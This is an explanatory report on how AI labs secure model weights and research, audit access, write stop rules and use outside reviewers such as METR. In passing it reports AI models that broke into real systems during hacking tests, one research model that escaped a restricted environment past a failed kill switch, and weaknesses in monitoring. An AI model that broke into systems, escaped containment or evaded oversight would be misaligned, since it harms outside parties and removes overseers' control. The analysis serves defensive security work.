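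Two-person authorisation requires a second person to approve a sensitive action. Suppose 50 engineers can copy the weights and each account has a 1% chance of being hijacked in a year. A thief then has about a 40% chance of hijacking at least one. If the thief also needs to hijack one of ten approvers' accounts, the chance falls to just under 4%. This assumes that the hijackings are independent, which is optimistic, since one convincing email might fool both an engineer and an approver. It also assumes that approvers don't approve requests from a hijacked engineer's account.

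The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave a network. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a preliminary version, which relies on model weights being very large. A thief could send out two terabytes of weights in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. At ten megabits per second, the transfer would take more than 18 days, giving the security team much longer to notice it. Anthropic expects to reach limits low enough to make an undetected theft very difficult, though it thinks it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. It also found that introducing the limits forced it to learn what data was leaving its systems.

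The same limit does almost nothing to protect research insights, because a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would get out in less than a hundredth of a second. A slow connection also wouldn't stop someone from carrying a hard drive out of the building.

### An engineer needs model weights at 11 pm

An engineer at an AI lab is testing a new model at 11 pm when she finds that the weights on her test machines are corrupted. The test has to finish by the next afternoon, and copying a fresh set will take two hours. With standing access she types one command and the copy starts at once. The lab could instead require several steps, with these invented but plausible delays:

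| Step | What happens | Delay before copying starts |
|---|---|---|
| Request | She taps her hardware key, names the model and the destination, and gives a reason | 2 minutes |
| Second approver | A colleague on night duty phones her to check that she made the request, then approves it | 10 minutes |
| Time limit | Her access ends after four hours | None |
| Log | The system records the request, the approval and the files she copies | None |
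| Emergency access | If nobody answers within 15 minutes, she can start the copy alone, which alerts the security team | 16 minutes, in place of the approver's 10 |

Normally the copy starts at 11:12 pm. If the approver doesn't answer, it starts at 11:18 pm. But if the lab has nobody on night duty and no emergency access, she has to wait until someone arrives at 8 am. Nearly all of that nine-hour delay comes from how the lab staffs the control, so the lab could keep the second approver and still avoid most of the wait.

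The benefit is that far fewer people can open the weights at any moment. Fifty engineers with standing access have 438,000 hours of access a year between them, counting nights and weekends. If they instead make 600 four-hour requests a year in total, they have 2,400 hours, or about 0.5% as much. An account hijacked at a random moment probably won't be able to open the weights. A patient intruder could wait until the engineer has access, or send a request in the engineer's name, so the approver should phone the engineer before approving a request.

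At 12 minutes each, the 600 requests take engineers 120 hours a year, and approvers would spend another 50 hours if each request took them five minutes. At $100 an hour, that time costs $17,000. Paying people to be on call at night might bring the total to $217,000. The system would be worth having at that price if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion theft by more than about one in 4,600.

Emergency access shouldn't bypass every control. It could let staff copy the weights to another secured machine but not to a laptop, and someone should review each use the next morning. If people use it for 12 of 600 requests, the lab can discuss each one, but 200 would mean that the night rota isn't working and emergency access has become routine.

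The lab should also ask whether she needs a copy of the weights. If a test needs only the model's answers, she could send questions to the model through a service that returns the answers without giving her the weights. That would be safer and might well be quicker.

Anthropic uses a similar procedure. Any employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically. The company doesn't report how long approvals usually take or what happens when nobody is available to give one.

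### How enforced controls get bypassed

If approval takes too long, the engineer may keep a spare copy of the weights in an ordinary folder to avoid asking again. She might password-protect the folder and feel that she has been fairly careful. In 2014 Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse gave the name "shadow security" to the substitutes that employees devise when they care about security but can't work with the official rules. Drawing on interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational organisation, they argued that managers should study these substitutes to see where the official rules don't fit the work.

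Shadow security can make an enforced control worse than no control. In the earlier calculation, misplaced copies caused an expected $5,000 of harm per occasion. Suppose enforcement stops all of those, but on 1% of occasions someone responds to the delay by keeping a spare copy on a laptop, where the chance of theft is one in 1,000. The expected harm then doubles to $10,000 per occasion.

It's unclear how common such copies are at AI labs. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart said that labs sometimes still stored model weights on researchers' laptops, though she expected the weights to move back into data centres. She wasn't describing secret copies, but a lab that allows weights on laptops will have trouble telling an authorised copy from a forgotten one. Ideally, the control should cover the copy as well as the request, so that weights can only go to approved machines and the system deletes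 them when access ends.

The interviews are good evidence that unworkable rules lead people to invent their own, but they don't show that even slight friction has this effect. People will put up with some delay if it happens rarely and they understand the reason. The 50 engineers in the example each make about one request a month, so the control takes each of them 12 minutes a month.

The lab can also offset that time by automating routine access forms. If an engineer fills in 20 forms a month at five minutes each, automating half of them saves her 50 minutes, compared with the 12 she loses to the stricter rule. According to the compliance budget theory, she should then be more willing to follow that rule. No study has tested this trade at an AI lab, but removing useless forms would be worthwhile anyway.

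A company should also count its exceptions. Almost every enforced control has some, such as an old program that can't use the new login. If a lab grants 100 exceptions a year and closes each after three months, about 25 will be open at any time. If it never closes them, it will have 300 after three years, and the written rule will give a misleading picture of its security. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. The company deserves credit for mentioning them, though it didn't say how many it had. A count of official exceptions also wouldn't include the engineer's spare copy, which someone would have to look for.

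### RAND's five security levels

AI developers often describe their security with a scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out in 2024 in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND identified 38 distinct ways of attacking model weights, estimated which attackers could manage each one, and defined five levels by the kind of attacker a lab could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers the lab could probably stop |
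|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Those organisations' top-priority operations |

The scale is useful because calling a lab "secure" means little without saying against whom. A lab that can stop a criminal gang may be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service with years to prepare. But the levels are hard to verify from outside. If a lab claims SL3 and has no known thefts, that could mean that its defences work, that nobody capable has tried, or that a theft went undetected.

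SL5 is a very demanding target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes the attackers as years ahead of the public state of the art. An essay from IFP, an American think tank, proposes a national effort to achieve SL5, which suggests that its supporters don't expect individual companies to reach it alone.

### What AI developers have promised

Anthropic's policy sets its own safety levels for models, called ASLs, and the third, ASL-3, isn't the same as RAND's SL3. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied ASL-3 protections as a precaution, before it had decided whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says they include more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

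The ASL-3 standard covers "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people with no access to systems that process model weights. Anyone who has such access, or can request it for a limited time, is a "sophisticated" insider and out of scope. That includes the 11 pm engineer. The two-person rule probably makes it harder for her to steal the weights, but Anthropic didn't promise that its controls would stop her. ASL-3 may therefore fall short of RAND's SL3, which includes insider threats.

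Some of the promises are easy to check because they include a number. Under the standard, 5% to 10% of employees were expected to work on security. Anthropic reported 5.2%, which barely meets the target and includes people in "security-adjacent" roles.

Anthropic reassessed some of its early assumptions in version 3.0 of its policy, about two and a half years after the original. According to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy*, one assumption had been that defending against state hackers might be beyond a single company and that governments would help. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that the new version added public security goals, against which progress is graded, and ambitious research on protecting information. Public goals make failure easier to see, but they are weaker than a rule that forbids releasing a model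 until particular controls are in place, because a company can miss a goal and carry on.

Google DeepMind tied its plans more directly to RAND's scale. In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended roughly SL2 security for models that could significantly help with a serious cyberattack, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. It also said that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures.

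OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and during development as well for a model with "Critical" capability. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations. Leaders who want to release a model can therefore overrule staff who want it better protected, though a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

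*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do about a Critical model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. By then the company had said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It would have been better to settle the details beforehand, because a company that writes the rule while a valuable model is waiting for release has a strong incentive to write one that the model can pass.

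The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must state which attackers their defences are meant to withstand, and these must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The code lists suitable measures but lets companies use others that achieve the same aims. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind the code is law. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices, including security, fit the code and California's law on advanced AI.

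All of these documents are companies' or regulators' descriptions of what should happen. Anthropic gives the most detail about controls already in place, and reports that outside experts who audited an early design suggested important improvements. It also holds several security certifications. These are useful evidence that the company has a serious process for managing security, but they don't show whether engineers can get round the two-person rule or how often they do.

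### What OpenAI changed after July

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after the Hugging Face breach, says that the company reduced standing access, isolated risky work more strictly from the internet, and removed shared services that an intruder might exploit. It also redesigned its networks so that breaking into one service should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. Work involving Astra had to meet the strictest requirements, and in mid-August much of it was still paused because it didn't yet meet them. The pause is good evidence that the company was enforcing the rule, since an optional standard would probably not have delayed work on its most important model.

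OpenAI said that 25% of its product engineers took part in a security sprint, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). According to the anonymous account, Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security in August. The two reports probably describe the same effort, although joining a sprint is a smaller commitment than moving to a new job. Sottiaux oversees product development, as AsiaOne reports, so he could free up engineers himself, while a security chief would have had to ask for them.

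OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a sprint with more than 250 people across more than 100 areas of the company's services. It took precedence over everything except critical business operations. On the first day, staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues. They were gathering existing reports of problems, so some of the 53 had probably been waiting. If so, the people responsible fixed them once management gave them the time, without needing better self-control.

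Follow-up checks on the sprint also found that engineers had approved some code fixes that had not yet reached all the running systems, so the rules were not yet fully enforced in practice. A company that counted only approved fixes would have overestimated its security.

OpenAI is planning another sprint with researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral. Sprints clear a backlog better than they prevent a new one. If 250 people fix 1,000 problems in a month and then return to building products that create 100 new problems a month, the backlog will be back in ten months unless someone keeps working on it. OpenAI says it is building an automated system to do that work continuously. It has not published evidence on how well the stricter access rules are holding up.

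### The cost to research

Enforced controls can slow research considerably. OpenAI said its changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and in August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. Some of the expense and delay came from rushing to make up for earlier neglect, so a lab that builds the controls in from the start would probably face less of both.

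Restricting what researchers can read may do more harm in the long run. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, says the comparatively open research practices of OpenAI and Anthropic help them recruit people and encourage creative work. A researcher who can't see another team's failed experiment may spend a month repeating it. Nobody has published a good estimate of this loss, and making one would be hard because a lab can't count the ideas its staff would have had with wider access.

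The conflict is greatest for research insights, which a lab can't lock up in one place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal them and proposed five security levels, each building on the one below. RAND presents these levels as a way to assess protection and doesn't tell labs which one to adopt. That seems right, since a lab could easily lose more from strict secrecy about a minor technique than from its theft.

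Closed compartments could also hide safety problems. Suppose 200 people can read the records of a test, and each has a 1% chance of noticing that the model is misbehaving. The chance that at least one of them notices is about 87%. If the lab restricts the records to eight people who are no more attentive, the chance falls to about 8%.

But people with access to information don't always look at it. OpenAI gave its staff unusually wide access, and the leaders who restarted the tests in July still didn't know what two groups of colleagues had seen. If the eight people in the example were assigned to read the records, and each had a 30% chance of spotting the problem, at least one would notice it about 94% of the time. A lab can also restrict the details of a training method while letting safety staff in every team read about what the resulting model does. These staff members' login accounts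 would then be attractive to a thief, so they would need better protection than most.

On balance, the case for strict controls on weights is much stronger than the case for closed compartments throughout a lab. Few people need to copy weights, and those who do can wait 12 minutes. Closed compartments would hinder the many people who need to read each other's research, often without knowing which parts will be useful.

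### When rivals do less

A lab might accept these burdens but worry that its competitors won't. Suppose two labs are level, and strict controls slow any lab that adopts them by a week a year. Ignoring the benefit of preventing theft, a lab that adopts them alone falls a week behind after a year, but neither falls behind if both have to adopt them.

*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company might change its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Even so, a rule with this exception gives staff less protection from commercial pressure, because someone can argue that a competitor already has weaker safeguards.

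Common rules would remove much of that argument. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to require AI developers, and the companies that host and use their models, to secure the systems they control. This is welcome, but companies find it easier to support a general duty than a specific one. OpenAI had lobbied on New York's AI law, whose sponsor said the lobbying weakened it.

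A common rule would have to be specific enough to enforce without requiring every lab to use the same technology. It could require that copying the weights takes more than one person, that access expires, and that each lab reports how many exceptions it has, while letting labs choose their own software. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for standards that can be updated and that interfere with work as little as possible. Both matter because an unworkable common rule would lead to shadow security at every lab.

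No American or European rule will bind every competitor, so a lab elsewhere could skip the controls and save the week a year they take. But if that lab had been relying on stolen weights to keep up, the other labs' controls would set it back by far more than a week.

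## How do audits and stop rules catch what the other safeguards miss?

A lab that reports how many exceptions it has made to its security rules may miss some. An audit by someone outside the team could find an engineer's spare copy of the model weights or an internet connection that a team opened for one test and never closed. But an audit usually finds a lapse after it has happened, and finding it does no good unless someone acts. A stop rule sets part of the response in advance by stating when work must halt and who halts it.

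### What an audit checks

An auditor at an AI lab would mostly compare records with what people and machines are doing:

| What the auditor examines | What she asks | What she might find |
|---|---|---|
| Access lists | Does each person still need this? | A guest who left the project last year |
| Exceptions | Has any passed its end date? | An old program still using only a password |
| Logs | Who copied what, when, and with whose approval? | Emergency access that nobody reviewed |
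| Settings | Do real machines match the company's standard? | A test environment open to the internet |

In a test attack, the company instead asks skilled people to break in by any route they can find. If they get in through a forgotten server, they have shown that one route works, but they may never look at the other 300. If they fail, the defences may be good or the attackers may have run out of time. An audit can find a needless permission that no attacker has used, but it tends to miss flaws that no rule covers. Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's code through OpenAI's community forum, starting from a software bug that no access list would have shown. An auditor might still have asked why a single employee's account had so much access.

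OpenAI is paying for more of these tests. In its next security sprint, researchers from the outside firm Cathedral will use OpenAI's models to test its defences. The company has also raised its top reward for outsiders who report an exceptional critical flaw to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That reward is cheap if it prevents one serious breach. However, bounty hunters can't see which employees share passwords or which exceptions have expired, so bounties do little about shortcuts inside the company.

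### How many records to check

Suppose a lab has 10,000 access grants, each allowing one person into one system, and 2% are improper. If an auditor picks 100 at random, the chance that she finds at least one improper grant is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

If only 0.2% are improper, the chance of finding one falls to about 18%, and she would have to check about 1,000 grants to raise it back to 87%. A clean sample is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Even if 3% of the grants were improper, 300 in all, a check of 100 would find none of them about 5% of the time.

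Random checks suit common lapses that each do little harm, but they can easily miss a rare lapse that could be disastrous. If 50 people can copy the model weights, the auditor should check all 50, which might take an afternoon. Software can check every access grant for an expiry date, leaving the auditor to judge whether people need their access.

An audit will miss problems in records that were left off its list, however large its sample. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases where its models had broken into real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks.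 They contained a fourth break-in, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude, the company's own model, reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged and found no further cases as serious as the four. Searching everything made sense because, if each break-in appeared in only one transcript, a random sample of a million would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. But Claude was reviewing the conduct of Claude models, and could have overlooked the same things they did. Preparing for METR's outside review also exposed the gap before METR had read the missing transcripts.

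### Why audits fail

People who know the date of an audit can prepare for it. A team might remove 40 guests from its project on Friday, pass the audit on Monday and let them all back in on Tuesday. The auditor can avoid this by choosing a date at random, or by reading logs from before she announced her visit.

Some audits check documents but not practice. An auditor who read only UnitedHealth's policy on multi-factor authentication might have passed the Change Healthcare portal that criminals later used to break in. Logs can also be misleading, as they were in the hospitals where nurses scanned a barcode on the doorframe instead of the one on the patient's wristband.

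Auditors may also go easy on whoever pays them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from independence and how much from the repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to measure than the quality of a lab's security. Still, this is much better evidence than the usual argument from common sense, and a lab could copy the arrangement by having its board choose and pay the auditors.

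An audit improves security only if someone has to act on its findings. GitGuardian warned an xAI employee about a published key, and the key still worked eight weeks later. Each finding needs a named person to fix it, a deadline, and someone more senior who is told if the deadline passes. The auditor should then check that the fix has reached the running system, because OpenAI found after its own sprint that some approved fixes had not yet reached all its systems.

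### The government review of Microsoft

In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the Microsoft-hosted email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and private experts, reported in April 2024 that the hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret that let them forge proof that they had logged in. Microsoft created the key in 2016. The company used to replace such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process caused a major outage, and it had no automatic alert for old keys.

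Stopping key rotation may have seemed sensible to Microsoft in 2021, because customers notice an outage at once but can't see an ageing key. An audit that listed every active key by age would have revealed the old key, but not the separate flaw that let a key for consumer accounts open organisations' email. The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, using detailed logs that many customers had not paid for.

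The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It couldn't fine Microsoft or order changes, but it could embarrass the company publicly. In May 2024 Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress on its security plans. The next month its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that security would determine a third of the individual-performance part of each leader's bonus.

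This gives executives a personal reason to finish security work, but it may be a weak one. Suppose the individual part is half of a $3 million bonus, so that $500,000 depends on security. If the executive also holds $15 million in company shares, a product launch that raises the share price by 5% earns her $750,000. She can also hit every security milestone if she helps to choose easy ones, so the board would need an outside view of whether the milestones mattered.

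The review board itself was easy to remove. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

### Leaders who promise to tighten security later

An executive who promises to tighten security after the next release may overestimate her own restraint as much as an engineer who promises to delete a key in the morning. She makes the promise when the following release is months away. By the time she has to keep it, a rival has announced something, the sales team has given customers a date, and the security work again looks like it can wait. If a lab releases a model every eight weeks, there is always another deadline within two months.

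This is an inference, because Nordgren's experiments did not involve executives, and he only suggested to Kellogg School of Management that one might ask how much oversight business leaders need. The executive could also be making a promise she never meant to keep, or putting off the work because of present bias. Even the exchange at OpenAI isn't an example, because executives answered their employees' warning by pointing to release dates, and nobody reported that they had promised to do better later.

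The company can give the engineer a control that she can't switch off alone, but the executive may be able to order someone to switch hers off. Coleridge had a similar problem when he hired porters to keep him from buying opium, because he was still their employer. A commitment that binds the executive has to involve someone she can't overrule, such as the board, an outside body with a contract, or a regulator.

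### Writing the stop rule beforehand

A stop rule should be specific enough that people under pressure don't have to interpret it. A lab testing a model's hacking ability might write: "If a model reaches any internet address that is not on the approved list, the duty officer stops the test within ten minutes." The rule names one person because if three people receive the same alert, each may wait for another to act. It should also protect that person from punishment for stopping a test that turns out to be harmless.

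Restarting deserves its own rule, because people want to get back to work once the immediate danger has passed. The lab could require approval from someone outside the team who has read the incident record and asked other teams what they have seen. Such an approver might have found out what OpenAI's leaders didn't know when they restarted the tests in July, but could also have asked the wrong people.

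After the breach, the security advisory firm IANS recommended much the same approach in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). It advises companies to define which behaviour by an AI agent counts as an incident, such as scanning a network or using credentials without permission. Companies should also decide in advance how to isolate the agent, and investigate before restoring its access.

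OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind. If its monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. After June's alert, the on-call staff let the test continue, but under the new rule staff should pause the activity if they are unsure.

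Some pauses will be unnecessary. Suppose a lab gets 200 such alerts a year, only one of them serious, and staff dismiss 150 of the false alarms in time. The other 49 false alarms lead to pauses. If each pause lasts four hours and costs $20,000, the unnecessary pauses cost $980,000 a year. The rule is worth having if stopping the serious case saves more than that, which seems likely when the alternative is a break-in at another company.

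Speed matters too. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, or if the system itself breaks down. If everything works, the whole process should take about an hour. An expert quoted by IANS said that during the July breach, the models took almost 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrative control over several groups of machines.

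But these safeguards may fail. On 20 September an internal OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in its internet address filtering, and the company's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI paused training for a second time. The improvements it had made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. A lab should therefore hold unannounced drills in which it stops real jobs.

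The weak points of OpenAI's written rule are the word "expected" and the lack of a named person with the final say. The company also doesn't describe requiring a second approval before a restart. After the breach, it did review workloads one at a time before letting them resume, which is better than restarting them all at once.

OpenAI had also made a larger commitment in advance. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that its Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development of a model that reached the "Critical" threshold, and that in August it paused some development over safety for the first time. This is encouraging, because the rule applied to a valuable model and the company did stop some of the work. But the pause is weak evidence that the written commitment works, because the breach had just happened and OpenAI might have paused anyway.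 OpenAI was also already rewriting the framework, and if executives can rewrite a threshold while a model is crossing it, they can avoid the commitment whenever they want.

### Outside reviewers at AI labs

Outsiders can judge whether a company has crossed its own threshold. METR has done more of this than most outside reviewers. It ran a pilot review of four companies in early 2026 (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*) and investigated the Hugging Face breach. Its reviews mostly concern what AI models might do and don't audit whether staff follow security rules, but they face the same problems of access and independence as such audits.

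In October 2026, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. They had read an internal version of the company's report. It included examples, missing from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker, so someone who read only the public report would have been too reassured.

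Anthropic may have had a good reason for each omission, but a company that chooses what to withhold tends to end up with a flattering public record. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions.

Reviewers had much better access the following month. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company has a reason to judge its models just below a threshold, so a second opinion is most useful there.

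METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose the removal, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. That is a reasonable compromise over trade secrets, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the evidence they can't see.

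Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be an effective check on it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges says the rules for accountants would probably require METR to step aside. He also notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, although Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

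The criticism of METR's authority seems right, since METR can only publish its findings, while a bank supervisor has legal powers. The criticism of its independence is harder to assess, because METR has published conclusions that Anthropic can't have liked. METR's access has also improved since Gyges wrote. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), in October Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as its own risk team, and it has no veto over their published risk analysis. Closer access lets reviewers see more, though sharing an office with the people they are judging could make them more sympathetic.

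Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, thinks it is too early to talk of auditing AI safety. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify, and that outside investigators should publish as much concrete evidence as they can. Scientists elsewhere could then judge both the company and the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to benefit from hiring friendly investigators. This partly answers Gyges, but only where the company allows the evidence to be published.

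Security rules are easier to audit than broad claims about safety. For example, the claim that two people approved every copy of the weights last month is either true or false, and an auditor with the logs could probably check it in a day. She could publish the number of violations without revealing how the company trains its models.

### Reporting without blame

An auditor sees only part of what staff see, so a lab also needs people to report problems, including their own shortcuts. American aviation has had a system for this since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally won't fine people or suspend their licences over a violation if they report it within ten days. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish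 them.

The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. A lab that copied the rule exactly would therefore protect someone who pasted a key by mistake, but not the engineer who deliberately pasted one at 11:30 at night to get a job running. To hear about security shortcuts, the lab would also have to promise leniency to people who report them promptly, while still punishing theft and concealment.

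Leniency might lead some people to take more shortcuts. In an invented example, staff paste 100 keys a year and, fearing punishment, report only ten. With leniency they paste 120 but report 72, or 60%, so the number of unreported keys falls from 90 to 48. Since the security team can cancel a reported key in minutes, the lab is probably safer despite the extra shortcuts. But if the number of shortcuts tripled while reporting stayed at 60%, the lab would be worse off.

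A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to combine strict information rules with open reporting. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was METR's technical contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

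OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

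The three dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but he says talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests, and their joint letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. In the letter, they also deny leaking to the press concerns about monitoring the Astra model. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

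Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT never completed the request. If so, an ordinary review of access lists should have caught that she still had it. That would not settle whether she misused the access, which depends on what she opened and why. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence.

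Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, including those who work on safety. But colleagues will decide whether to speak up based on what they believe happened. If ten people notice a fault and each has a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 97%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 40%.

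OpenAI could reduce that fear without publishing confidential material. It could let someone independent of management examine the evidence and announce whether it supports the dismissals. It could also give staff a written list of what they may tell an outside evaluator, and name a person who can answer quickly when the list doesn't cover something.
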